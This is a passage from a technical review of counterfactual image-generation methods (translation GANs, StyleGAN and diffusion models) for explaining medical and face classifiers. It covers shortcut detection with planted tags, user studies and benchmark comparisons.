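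Attri-Net avoids part of the difficulty by making the translation a step in the classification. As Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe it, a network based on StarGAN receives an X-ray x and a disease c and produces a map M_c(x). Adding the map to the image should remove the disease. The method averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves a 10 by 10 grid, and predicts the disease from this grid alone:

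$$p(c\mid x)=\text{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\bar M_{ij}\Bigr)$$

M̄ᵢⱼ is the average of the map in block (i, j), and wᵢⱼ is a learned weight. The map shows how the image differs from images without the disease, and the weights determine how much each part of that difference counts. If a tag differs between the classes but lies in a block with zero weight, it has no effect on the final step. The map and weights can explain only Attri-Net's own predictions, not those of a classifier that someone else has already trained.

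Networks with similar accuracy can produce very different maps. With only the classification loss, Attri-Net reached an AUC of 0.756 on one X-ray dataset, but its maps for sick and healthy images were hard to tell apart, scoring 0.436 on a scale where 0.25 means no difference and 1 is ideal. Adding an adversarial loss and a penalty on the size of the map raised this score to 0.954, but the AUC only to 0.778. The extra losses largely determine how clear the explanation looks, so its clarity is weak evidence of how well the network predicts.

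The 2024 study also planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in half of the cardiomegaly images. In the average map for cardiomegaly, the strongest 10% of pixels covered 74.7% of the tag. Sun and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty on any part of the map outside the centre of the image, and the figure fell to 0.2%. They conclude that the network had become less dependent on the tag. That is plausible, but the lower figure is weak evidence for it, because the penalty removes the tag from the map by design. The translator still receives the whole image, and could respond to the tag by exaggerating the heart in the centre. Deleting the tag from test images and comparing the predictions would show whether the network still depends on it.

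A fainter copy of the text appeared in the average map for edema (fluid in the lungs), although nobody had planted the tag for that disease. Sun and colleagues suggest that edema and cardiomegaly often occur together, and infer that Attri-Net used the tag to diagnose edema. The co-occurrence is enough to explain the text. If the tag is more common among edema patients than among others, it is a class difference for edema too, and a translator will tend to remove it. Whether the edema prediction used the tag depends on the weights in those blocks.

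More recent tests vary the planted cue and control it more closely. Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag at a known place in photographs of faces, and also drew simple images of a square with known position and brightness. In the second set, the classifier learned to use the background, which covers more pixels than the square. For tissue images in which tissue type was correlated with hospital, they trained a checking network on the full dataset, where the two were unrelated. This network could recognise tissue and hospital separately, which is especially useful when a shortcut and a disease usually appear together.

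*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) changes only the suspected shortcut. The researchers linked pleural effusion to the view (the direction from which the machine takes the X-ray), then flipped the view and ran the classifier again. Under the strongest link, the change rate was 0.593, and adding view-flipped images to the training data reduced it to 0.115. Neither repeating the under-represented images nor ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation kept reliance on the view close to its unbiased level. Flipping the view also reveals the shortcut without an unbiased test set, which a hospital may not have. The method assumes that the generator changes nothing else that matters, and the paper admits that real data probably violate the method's assumptions.

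### A change of age that also changed sex

In *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023) measured such unintended changes in brain scans. They compared three generators that alter a person's apparent age or sex. Their own, CounterSynth, follows StarGAN but changes only the brain's shape, as the model of Arudkar and colleagues does. LGAN, adapted from an earlier model of ageing, adds a mask of changes to the scan. SGAN is an adapted 3D StyleGAN, not a StarGAN. StyleGAN normally creates images from random numbers, so Pombo and colleagues added a network that extracts style codes from scans.

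They then ran a sex classifier, 99.2% accurate on real scans, on scans in which only the age should have changed.

| Generator | Sex classifier's accuracy after a change of age |
|---|---|
| CounterSynth | 97.6% |
| LGAN | 94.2% |
| SGAN | 86.3% |

After SGAN changed the age in people's scans, the classifier got the sex wrong for about 14% of them, compared with less than 1% for real scans. Pombo and colleagues conclude that SGAN alters features related to sex even when it is set to change only age.

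Part of the reason may be that SGAN takes the target age from another person's scan instead of accepting it directly, and the codes from that scan can carry more than the person's age. SGAN also produced blurred scans with white smears outside the brain, which might have confused the sex classifier without making any brain look more male or female. A fairer comparison would use SGAN to reproduce each scan at its original age and measure the classifier's accuracy on the results. If that accuracy were also 86%, the cause would be the image quality rather than the change of age.

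If an age classifier assigned all of SGAN's images to the intended age group, a difference map would still include sex-related changes in the explanation of an age decision. Even CounterSynth's 97.6% means only that few scans crossed the sex classifier's boundary, and it would not reflect smaller shifts towards the other sex.

Diffusion models can have a related fault. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes "attribute amplification", in which strengthening the requested change also strengthens attributes that should have stayed the same. This happens because a single guidance weight applies to every attribute. To fix this, the paper divides the attributes into groups and gives each group its own weight, which requires knowing the attributes beforehand.

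### Balancing the data and editing one feature

A translator is less likely to change a tag that is equally common in both classes. In the lesion and tag example, one could choose training images so that the tag appears in half of each class while the lesion still differs between them. A translator trained on these images should remove the lesion and leave the tag, although the losses would still allow it to swap tags between patients. If f's score then falls to 0.05, f is the lesion-only or the "both" classifier, and if it stays at 0.95, f is the tag-only or the "either" classifier. A second translator, trained with the lesion balanced instead, would distinguish the two classifiers in each pair. Together, the translators give the two lower rows of the table without the artificial borders created by pasting pixels from one image into another.

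Balancing can mean discarding most of the images. Taking equal numbers from all four groups of Kumar and colleagues would keep about 3,500 of the 15,790 images with the dot and 1,040 of the 6,666 with devices. The COVID-19 collections can't be balanced at all, because two of the four groups are empty. Physics World reports that DeGrave and Janizek therefore want every hospital in a study to supply both positive and negative cases. Using a single source is not enough either, because their networks showed a similar drop in performance when trained on a dataset from a single region, which researchers had presumed to be safer.

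The choice of patients can also create a class difference where hardly any exists. In one experiment, Pombo and colleagues selected participants so that the correlation between sex and a large volume of white-matter damage rose from 0.04 in the full dataset to 0.84. A translator trained on that selection to add white-matter damage would probably also make many brains look male. Comparing translators trained on differently selected subsets of the same scans would expose the problem, if both subsets contain enough patients of each kind.

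Restoring one feature at a time doesn't require a new translator, but it does require isolating the feature, which is easy for a tag and difficult for a diffuse opacity. *RoentMod* (2025) describes RadEdit, a diffusion model that restricts its edits to a region drawn by a person, which makes it less likely to add a tube or pacemaker elsewhere. The method of Kelly and colleagues also lets the user choose a region and test whether changes there are enough to flip the decision. In both cases, a control edit of the same size elsewhere in the image would show whether f responds to the feature or only to the image having been edited.

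Some newer generators avoid altering shortcuts. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats changes to spurious features as unwanted and guides the generator away from them. In an audit, this could hide a classifier's reliance on the tag. If f uses the tag, a generator that never changes the tag will either flip the decision by changing the lesion or fail to flip it. A classifier that uses only the tag would then seem hard to explain, and the audit could miss the fault.

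### Controls with different classifiers and random labels

An independent translator produces the same image for every classifier, so one can compare classifiers on the same pair of original and translated images. Suppose one classifier learns from X-rays with the tag in its usual place, and another from the same X-rays with tags added or removed at random, so that the tag doesn't help it predict the class. A working attribution method should mark the tag only for the first classifier. If the two attribution maps look alike, they mainly show what the translator changed. Before comparing the maps, one should add the tag alone to some real images to confirm that the classifiers respond to it differently.

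A stricter test is to shuffle the labels, train f on them and run the whole procedure again. This classifier has learned nothing general about pneumonia, but the translator still adds convincing opacity. Most translations should fail to flip the classifier's decisions reliably, and those that pass a filter do so largely by chance. If the surviving examples still look like good explanations, that is because of the translator and the selection. Some heatmaps have failed a similar test. Sun and colleagues describe research from 2018 in which these heatmaps stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the network's weights.

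Shuffling the labels for the translator, by contrast, measures the noise of the method. If each X-ray is assigned to set A or set B at random, the sets have no systematic difference to translate, and a good translator should return each image almost unchanged. Any changes it does make are noise. If f's decision flips for 3% of these images and for 95% after the real translation, noise explains little. If it flips for 30% of the images in the shuffled run, even a high flip rate after the real translation deserves less trust. The translator needs the same architecture, loss weights and number of images in both runs. For a translator with a classifier loss, the comparison works only if f is kept out of training, because that loss would otherwise still push every image towards a flip.

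### Translation along named concepts

In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) change named features instead of translating an image from one class to another in a single step. Their StarGAN takes a photograph of a face and a list of concepts, such as grey hair, glasses and makeup. It can change one concept and is meant to keep the rest. They then run the classifier f, which labels people as young or old, on the result. Their "probability of sufficiency" is the share of decisions that change.

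| Change made to people whom f had classified as young | Share that f then classified as old |
|---|---|
| Add grey hair | 31.8% |
| Add glasses | 0.2% |
| Remove makeup | 0.0% |
| Make the person old | 97.2% |

An ordinary translator from young to old would probably add grey hair, wrinkles and sometimes glasses together, so all of them would seem responsible for the change in the classifier's prediction. Changing each one separately suggests that grey hair is often enough by itself, while glasses hardly ever are. Grey hair was enough for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women, which could point to a bias worth examining before anyone uses the classifier.

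Changing one concept can change others, as when ageing makes grey hair more likely. Bjøru and colleagues therefore add a causal model, a diagram with probabilities that describes these effects. It made little difference for a change of age in the whole group, where treating the concepts as independent gave 96.6% instead of 97.2%. It made more difference for makeup and a classifier of attractiveness. Adding makeup was sufficient for 41.0% of young women whom f had rated unattractive, but for only 35.3% when the other concepts stayed fixed. In their model, makeup also changes the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. Both figures are useful, but only the lower one is meant to isolate makeup, so it is the better starting point for an auditor who wants to know whether f relies on makeup.

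All these percentages assume that StarGAN changes only the intended concept. Its training includes a classifier for every concept, which discourages it from ageing a face when it should only turn the hair grey. Bjøru and colleagues looked at the images to check that other concepts stayed the same. A stricter check would be the one Pombo and colleagues used, a separate network that estimates age before and after the hair changes.

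Another error can arise because the dataset labels everyone as either young or old. When StarGAN changes a person's hair, it may also shift a face near the boundary towards a typical young or old one, even though the age label stays the same. The classifier f might then change its decision because of that small shift, and the explanation would attribute the change to the hair. To avoid this, one can compare the altered face with the face StarGAN produces when every concept keeps its value, instead of with the original photograph.

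The list of concepts limits what the method can find. If a shortcut is missing from the list but usually accompanies grey hair, StarGAN may learn to change both when it edits "grey hair". Bjøru and colleagues warn that this can happen when f and the generator are trained on the same data, as theirs were, because both then learn the same accidental correlation. Training the generator on images from another source could avoid this. But if those images lack the hospital's tag, the generator cannot add it, so the tag would have to be tested by hand.

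## Comparisons with heatmaps and with other image generators

An accurate explanation can still fail to help its reader, so Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual, their CycleGAN with a classifier loss, on people as well as on the pneumonia classifier. Their 2022 user study compared its translated X-rays with two kinds of heatmap.

### A study with 118 lay participants

Mertes and colleagues recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 118 people, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. They randomly assigned each person to see counterfactual X-rays, LIME explanations or LRP explanations. LIME fits a simple model to f's behaviour around one image and highlights the most important patches (five in this study). LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) divides the score among the pixels by passing it back through the network.

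The participants saw 12 X-rays, six that f had classified correctly and six that it had misclassified. Half of f's decisions were healthy and half were pneumonia. A slider faded each X-ray into its explanation. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted f's decision and then learned what f had decided. A perfect diagnostician who assumed that f was always right would have predicted only half of its decisions correctly.

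The table gives the advantage of the counterfactual group as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting f's decisions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what f pays attention to | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |
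| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |

An effect size of 1.5 is very large. If scores are normally distributed, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of the people who saw heatmaps.

The published figures for trust compared with LIME are inconsistent. The p-value is 0.07, but the t-value of −0.29 would give a p-value of almost 0.8, so one of them is probably a misprint. Either the difference narrowly missed statistical significance or the two groups trusted f almost equally. More trust would not necessarily have been a good result, because f was wrong about half of these X-rays. Participants learned its decisions but not the true diagnoses, so they had little basis for judging whether it deserved their trust.

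The large effect on prediction may come from the visible direction of the change rather than from a better understanding of f. GANterfactual moves an X-ray away from the class that f assigned. If the slider makes the lungs cloudier, f must have classified the X-ray as healthy, and if it clears them, as pneumonia. A participant who noticed this could predict nearly every classification without learning what f relies on. Training the translator to aim for full certainty made the direction of the change easier to see. The heatmaps didn't reveal the classification in this way, because they showed only the areas that supported it, whichever class it was. A stricter test would have people study some explained X-rays and then predict f's classifications of new ones without explanations.

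The descriptions are better evidence, since a participant could not get them right only by noticing the direction of the change. Annotators gave points to participants who named opacity as a sign of pneumonia and clarity as a sign of health. People who had seen heatmaps often named places instead, such as the abdomen or the spine. But the scoring assumes that f relies on opacity, which the researchers expected from the labels but did not test separately. If f had used a shortcut near the abdomen, a participant who named the abdomen would have been right but received no points. Translations from a CycleGAN trained without f might also have led people to name opacity, even though they would have contained no information about f.

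Pneumonia is also a favourable case for counterfactual images, because cloudy and clear lungs differ in texture and a heatmap may highlight the same area for both decisions. Mertes and colleagues recommend their method for tasks of this kind but make no general claim about tasks that depend on the presence or position of objects. A version whose images stay nearer the decision boundary might suit experts better, but they had not tested it thoroughly.

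### Studies with clinicians

Later evidence from experts is less impressive and comes from other image generators. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, half of them false positives, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated each prediction twice, once with three heatmaps and once with a short animation in which an autoencoder gradually removed the features behind the prediction.

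A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. The animation raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their confidence in false positives also rose, by 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. So they became only slightly better at telling correct predictions from false ones. The results were best for lung masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, which the animation revealed by shrinking the port. One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was using chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung, which would be a shortcut because the tube is part of the treatment.

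In other studies, experts judged whether the images make medical sense. Ilanchezian and colleagues used a diffusion model on retinal photographs and had five ophthalmologists grade 20 real and 20 generated ones as healthy or diseased. The ophthalmologists agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. Most participants in an earlier test had taken the chosen generated photographs for real, so the result applies to the more realistic images. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists listed the main signs of three chest diseases and then checked generated X-rays for them. Checking against such a list can confirm known signs of disease, but it would miss cues unrelated to disease, such as a hospital's letter in the corner of the X-ray.

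These studies do not test whether clinicians understand a classifier better with a CycleGAN or StarGAN than with heatmaps. The strong result for lay participants may therefore not apply to clinicians, who would use such explanations at work.

### What other generators control

A translator between two classes applies every difference it has learned between them at once. StylEx, the 2021 method that Lang and colleagues used on retinal photographs, splits the change into smaller parts. It trains a StyleGAN together with an encoder that finds the generator's internal settings for a real image. The generator also receives f's scores for the image, and a loss penalises differences between f's scores for the original and reconstructed images.

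After training, StylEx tries the settings one at a time and keeps the one with the largest average effect on f's score. It then sets aside the images for which that setting is enough and repeats the search on the rest. This produces a list of separate changes, such as whiter hair or added glasses, each with a measured effect on f. *CheXplaining in Style* applies the idea to chest X-rays with a much faster search. Ilanchezian and colleagues object that StyleGAN counterfactuals of the retina show signs of the target class before the classifier's decision changes.

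**Diffusion models.** Most recent methods use a diffusion model. They add noise to the real image and remove it in steps, using the gradient of f at each step to move the image towards the target class. The generator can learn from unlabelled images, so in many of these methods the class information comes only from f.

The difficulty is that f has learned from clean images, while the image being edited is full of noise. DiME, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2022, solves this by fully denoising a copy at every step, which is slow. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) replaces the copy with a rough one-step estimate. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the amount of noise fixed instead. They mix the real image x with random noise n,

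$$z=(1-t)\,x+t\,n,\qquad t=0.4$$

and adjust z up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a generator predicts a clean image from z in one step, and f scores it. The method stops when f gives the target class a score of at least 0.85.

When Zeng and colleagues turned off the early stop in a test on smiling faces, the flip rate stayed at 99.9%, but the average number of other facial attributes that changed rose from 1.22 to 1.42, and the images became less realistic. This supports the concern about GANterfactual's target of full certainty.

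Their method also uses a heatmap to determine where the image may change. It finds the pixels to which f is most sensitive, allows edits in the largest connected area of them, and leaves the rest of the image almost untouched. This prevents many irrelevant edits, but the method therefore cannot show that f relies on average brightness or on two distant features at once.

**Fixed regions.** Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint*, let the user choose the area in advance. They give an example in which an older method changed a photograph of a jay until the classifier called it a bulbul, another bird. The head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption had all changed, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Their own method fills in a chosen region R, guided by f, under the condition

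$$(1-R)\odot x'=(1-R)\odot x$$

where R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Everything outside the region stays exactly as it was. If the decision flips when only the head has changed, then the change to the head caused the flip.

This is an improvement over an unrestricted translation, but it doesn't show that the head was the reason for the original decision. Sobieski and colleagues also tried randomly chosen regions covering 10% to 20% of the image, and still flipped between 87.6% and 96.9% of the decisions on three pairs of animal classes. They present this as a sign of the method's versatility, but it also means that a guided generator can flip a decision through almost any part of the picture, including parts that may have contributed little to the original score. They admit that, without a known correct answer, it remains difficult to verify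 what the classifier uses.

**Searching a generator's code.** Goldwasser and Hooker use an existing generator G and leave its weights alone. They find the code z that reproduces the real image, then repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the score for the target class:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

The step size is η, and the search ends when f reaches the desired score. This is an adversarial attack on the code instead of the pixels. The method has no distance penalty to adjust, but it works badly for images that the generator cannot reproduce. The final image should therefore be compared with the reconstruction instead of the real photograph, since the reconstruction already differs from the photograph before the search begins.

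To put the change into words, they train predictors for named attributes such as lipstick or glasses. For a yes-or-no attribute a with predictor g_a, the importance score is

$$\phi_a=g_a(x')-g_a(x)$$

The formula for these scores does not include f, so a score measures how much lipstick the search removed, not how much f's output depended on it. Difference maps have the same limitation. Goldwasser and Hooker nevertheless present the scores as the factors that drive a classifier's predictions. The scores also cover only the attributes on the list. In one example, a classifier's decision about gender flipped after the search had shortened the person's hair, but the list had no entry for hair length, and the nearest attribute available was wavy hair.

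Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, add a term that rewards codes typical of the target class. They use a normalizing flow, a generative model that can calculate probability densities exactly, to estimate how typical a code is. This term brings back part of the problem with translators, because it rewards typical features whether or not f uses them. High density did not guarantee good images either. Of the three methods they compared on faces, an older one had the highest density and by far the worst image quality.

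### Head-to-head measurements

Few studies compare translation GANs with these newer methods on the same classifier. *MedDiME* (2026), which presents a diffusion method for medical images, compares it only with other diffusion methods. Lenkiewicz and colleagues cite GANterfactual but test only against autoencoder-based methods, and Zeng and colleagues include neither CycleGAN nor StarGAN in their tables.

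An exception is the September 2026 study by Kelly and colleagues, which compares GANterfactual, the diffusion model MoPaDi and their own generator-free method. They tested the methods on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled healthy or benign. A counterfactual counted as successful only if it flipped the classifier's decision and stayed within a given distance of the original. Only 1% of image pairs in the dataset are farther apart than the largest distance they allowed.

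GANterfactual flipped the classifier's decision on most of the brain scans, but none of its images fell within even the largest limit on pixel-by-pixel distance. The translated scans also resembled one another far more than the originals did, which suggests mode collapse. MoPaDi flipped decisions too, but its images were also much further from the originals than those of the method without a generator. That method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within a fairly small perceptual distance. On skin lesions, it did best at small distances, but both generators overtook it when larger changes were allowed.

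The result is a serious warning about GANterfactual but not a fair measure of translation GANs in general. Kelly and colleagues trained both generators with default settings, and the brain scans came from only 110 patients. Distances that large suggest training failed on this dataset, whereas GANterfactual's published chest X-rays keep the ribs and the overall structure. The criterion also favours small changes, so an adversarial perturbation would do extremely well on it, and they did not use a second classifier to check for one.

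Kelly and colleagues also argue, and their results illustrate, that three things shape a generated image: the decision boundary of f, what the generator has learned about realistic images, and artefacts of the search. If nearly all translated scans look alike, the pattern they share probably comes more from the generator than from f.

The table shows progress among the newer methods, using results that Zeng and colleagues report for adding or removing a smile in photographs of faces. Lower Fréchet inception distances mean more realistic images.

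| Method | Fréchet inception distance | Other attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE (2021) | 107.0 | 7.41 | not given |
| DiME (2022) | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE (2023) | 3.2 | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| Sobieski and colleagues | 3.0 | 1.22 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 2.5 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2.0 | 1.22 | 99.9% |

The flip rate was already high in 2022, so it no longer separates good methods from bad ones. Since then, methods have improved mostly in realism and in leaving other attributes unchanged. Sobieski and colleagues point out that the realism score is somewhat inflated, because a method that copies most of the original pixels will score well even if the edited part looks poor.

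The newer methods are also much faster than early diffusion methods. Ilanchezian and colleagues needed 1.14 minutes per retinal photograph, while Zeng and colleagues made 1,000 counterfactuals of small face images in 6.37 minutes, about 0.4 seconds each. The images and hardware differ, so this comparison is rough.

### Where translation GANs still have an advantage

A trained translator needs only one pass through one network, with no search for each image, which is why Zhao could describe the StarGAN version as real-time in 2020. Zeng and colleagues' method needs up to 15 rounds, each of which includes 20 noisy copies of the image to decide where to edit. A translator of similar size should therefore be faster. The difference could matter for an archive of a million scans, but it would hardly matter to someone examining one decision.

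Training requirements can reverse the advantage. Zeng and colleagues trained one generator per dataset, in 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics cards, and can use it with any classifier for those images. GANterfactual needs a new translator for every classifier, and for every pair of classes if there are more than two. A StarGAN trained independently of the classifier avoids both requirements.

Unlike gradient-guided methods, an independent translator works when a company or hospital provides only the classifier's scores. It is also the more direct tool for researchers who want to know how two classes differ.

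The case for GANs on small, specialised datasets is less certain. In *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging*, Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025) write that GANs need relatively few abnormal examples. But they replaced the GAN in their own earlier approach with a diffusion model, partly because of mode collapse and partly because GANs can produce round blobs, which might look like tumours or clots in a medical image. The failure on scans from 110 patients is further evidence that a small dataset can be a problem for GANs too. Even so, *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, from May 2026, still builds on CycleGAN.

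Diffusion methods now look like a better choice than translation GANs for realistic images, small changes and control over where those changes occur, when the gradients of the classifier f are available. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the benchmarks that show diffusion methods improving don't include translation GANs.

### Class difference and reliance in the newer methods

Suppose again that pneumonia X-rays tend to carry a hospital's letter, and that f relies only on cloudy lungs. A translator trained on the labels will tend to add both. The newer methods should add the letter less often, for different reasons:

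- StylEx would find that changing the letter has no effect on f and leave it off the list, provided that one setting controls the letter and another the lungs.
- A diffusion model gets no push from f towards the letter. It may still add one, because its training images taught it that cloudy lungs and letters go together. A mask based on f's sensitivity should prevent this.
- With a fixed region, the user can exclude the corner of the image altogether.
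- The search by Goldwasser and Hooker gets no push towards the letter either, but nothing stops a step in the code from changing the lungs and the letter together.
- The density term of Lenkiewicz and colleagues favours the letter, since it is typical of pneumonia images in this dataset.

The results on faces are consistent with this. Even the best methods in the table changed more than one other attribute on average when they only had to change a smile. Some of those attributes may have affected f, but the count doesn't show which.

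If either cloudy lungs or the letter is enough to flip the classifier f, a search for the smallest change may add only one of them, even with better image quality. One can search twice, restricting changes first to the lungs and then to the corner. But searches restricted to random regions also succeed, so a flip in the corner does not show that f responds to the letter. The generator might have drawn something else there that fools f. Adding the real letter by hand would show whether the letter itself causes the flip.

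Gradient-guided methods can also produce adversarial changes. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the images really changed class only when the classifier had been trained to resist adversarial perturbations. A flip rate of 100% for an ordinary classifier may therefore include many images that changed the classifier's prediction without really changing class.

Zeng and colleagues come closer to a test with a known shortcut. They removed pacemakers from chest X-rays and flipped every decision, with an average pixel change of 0.049, against 0.088 for DiME. This shows that the method can remove a known object with little damage to the rest of the image, but not whether a disease classifier relies on pacemakers. A comparison across generators could reuse the design of Kumar and colleagues, with one classifier that relies on the pacemaker and one that ignores it. A good method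 should remove the pacemaker only when explaining the classifier that relies on it.
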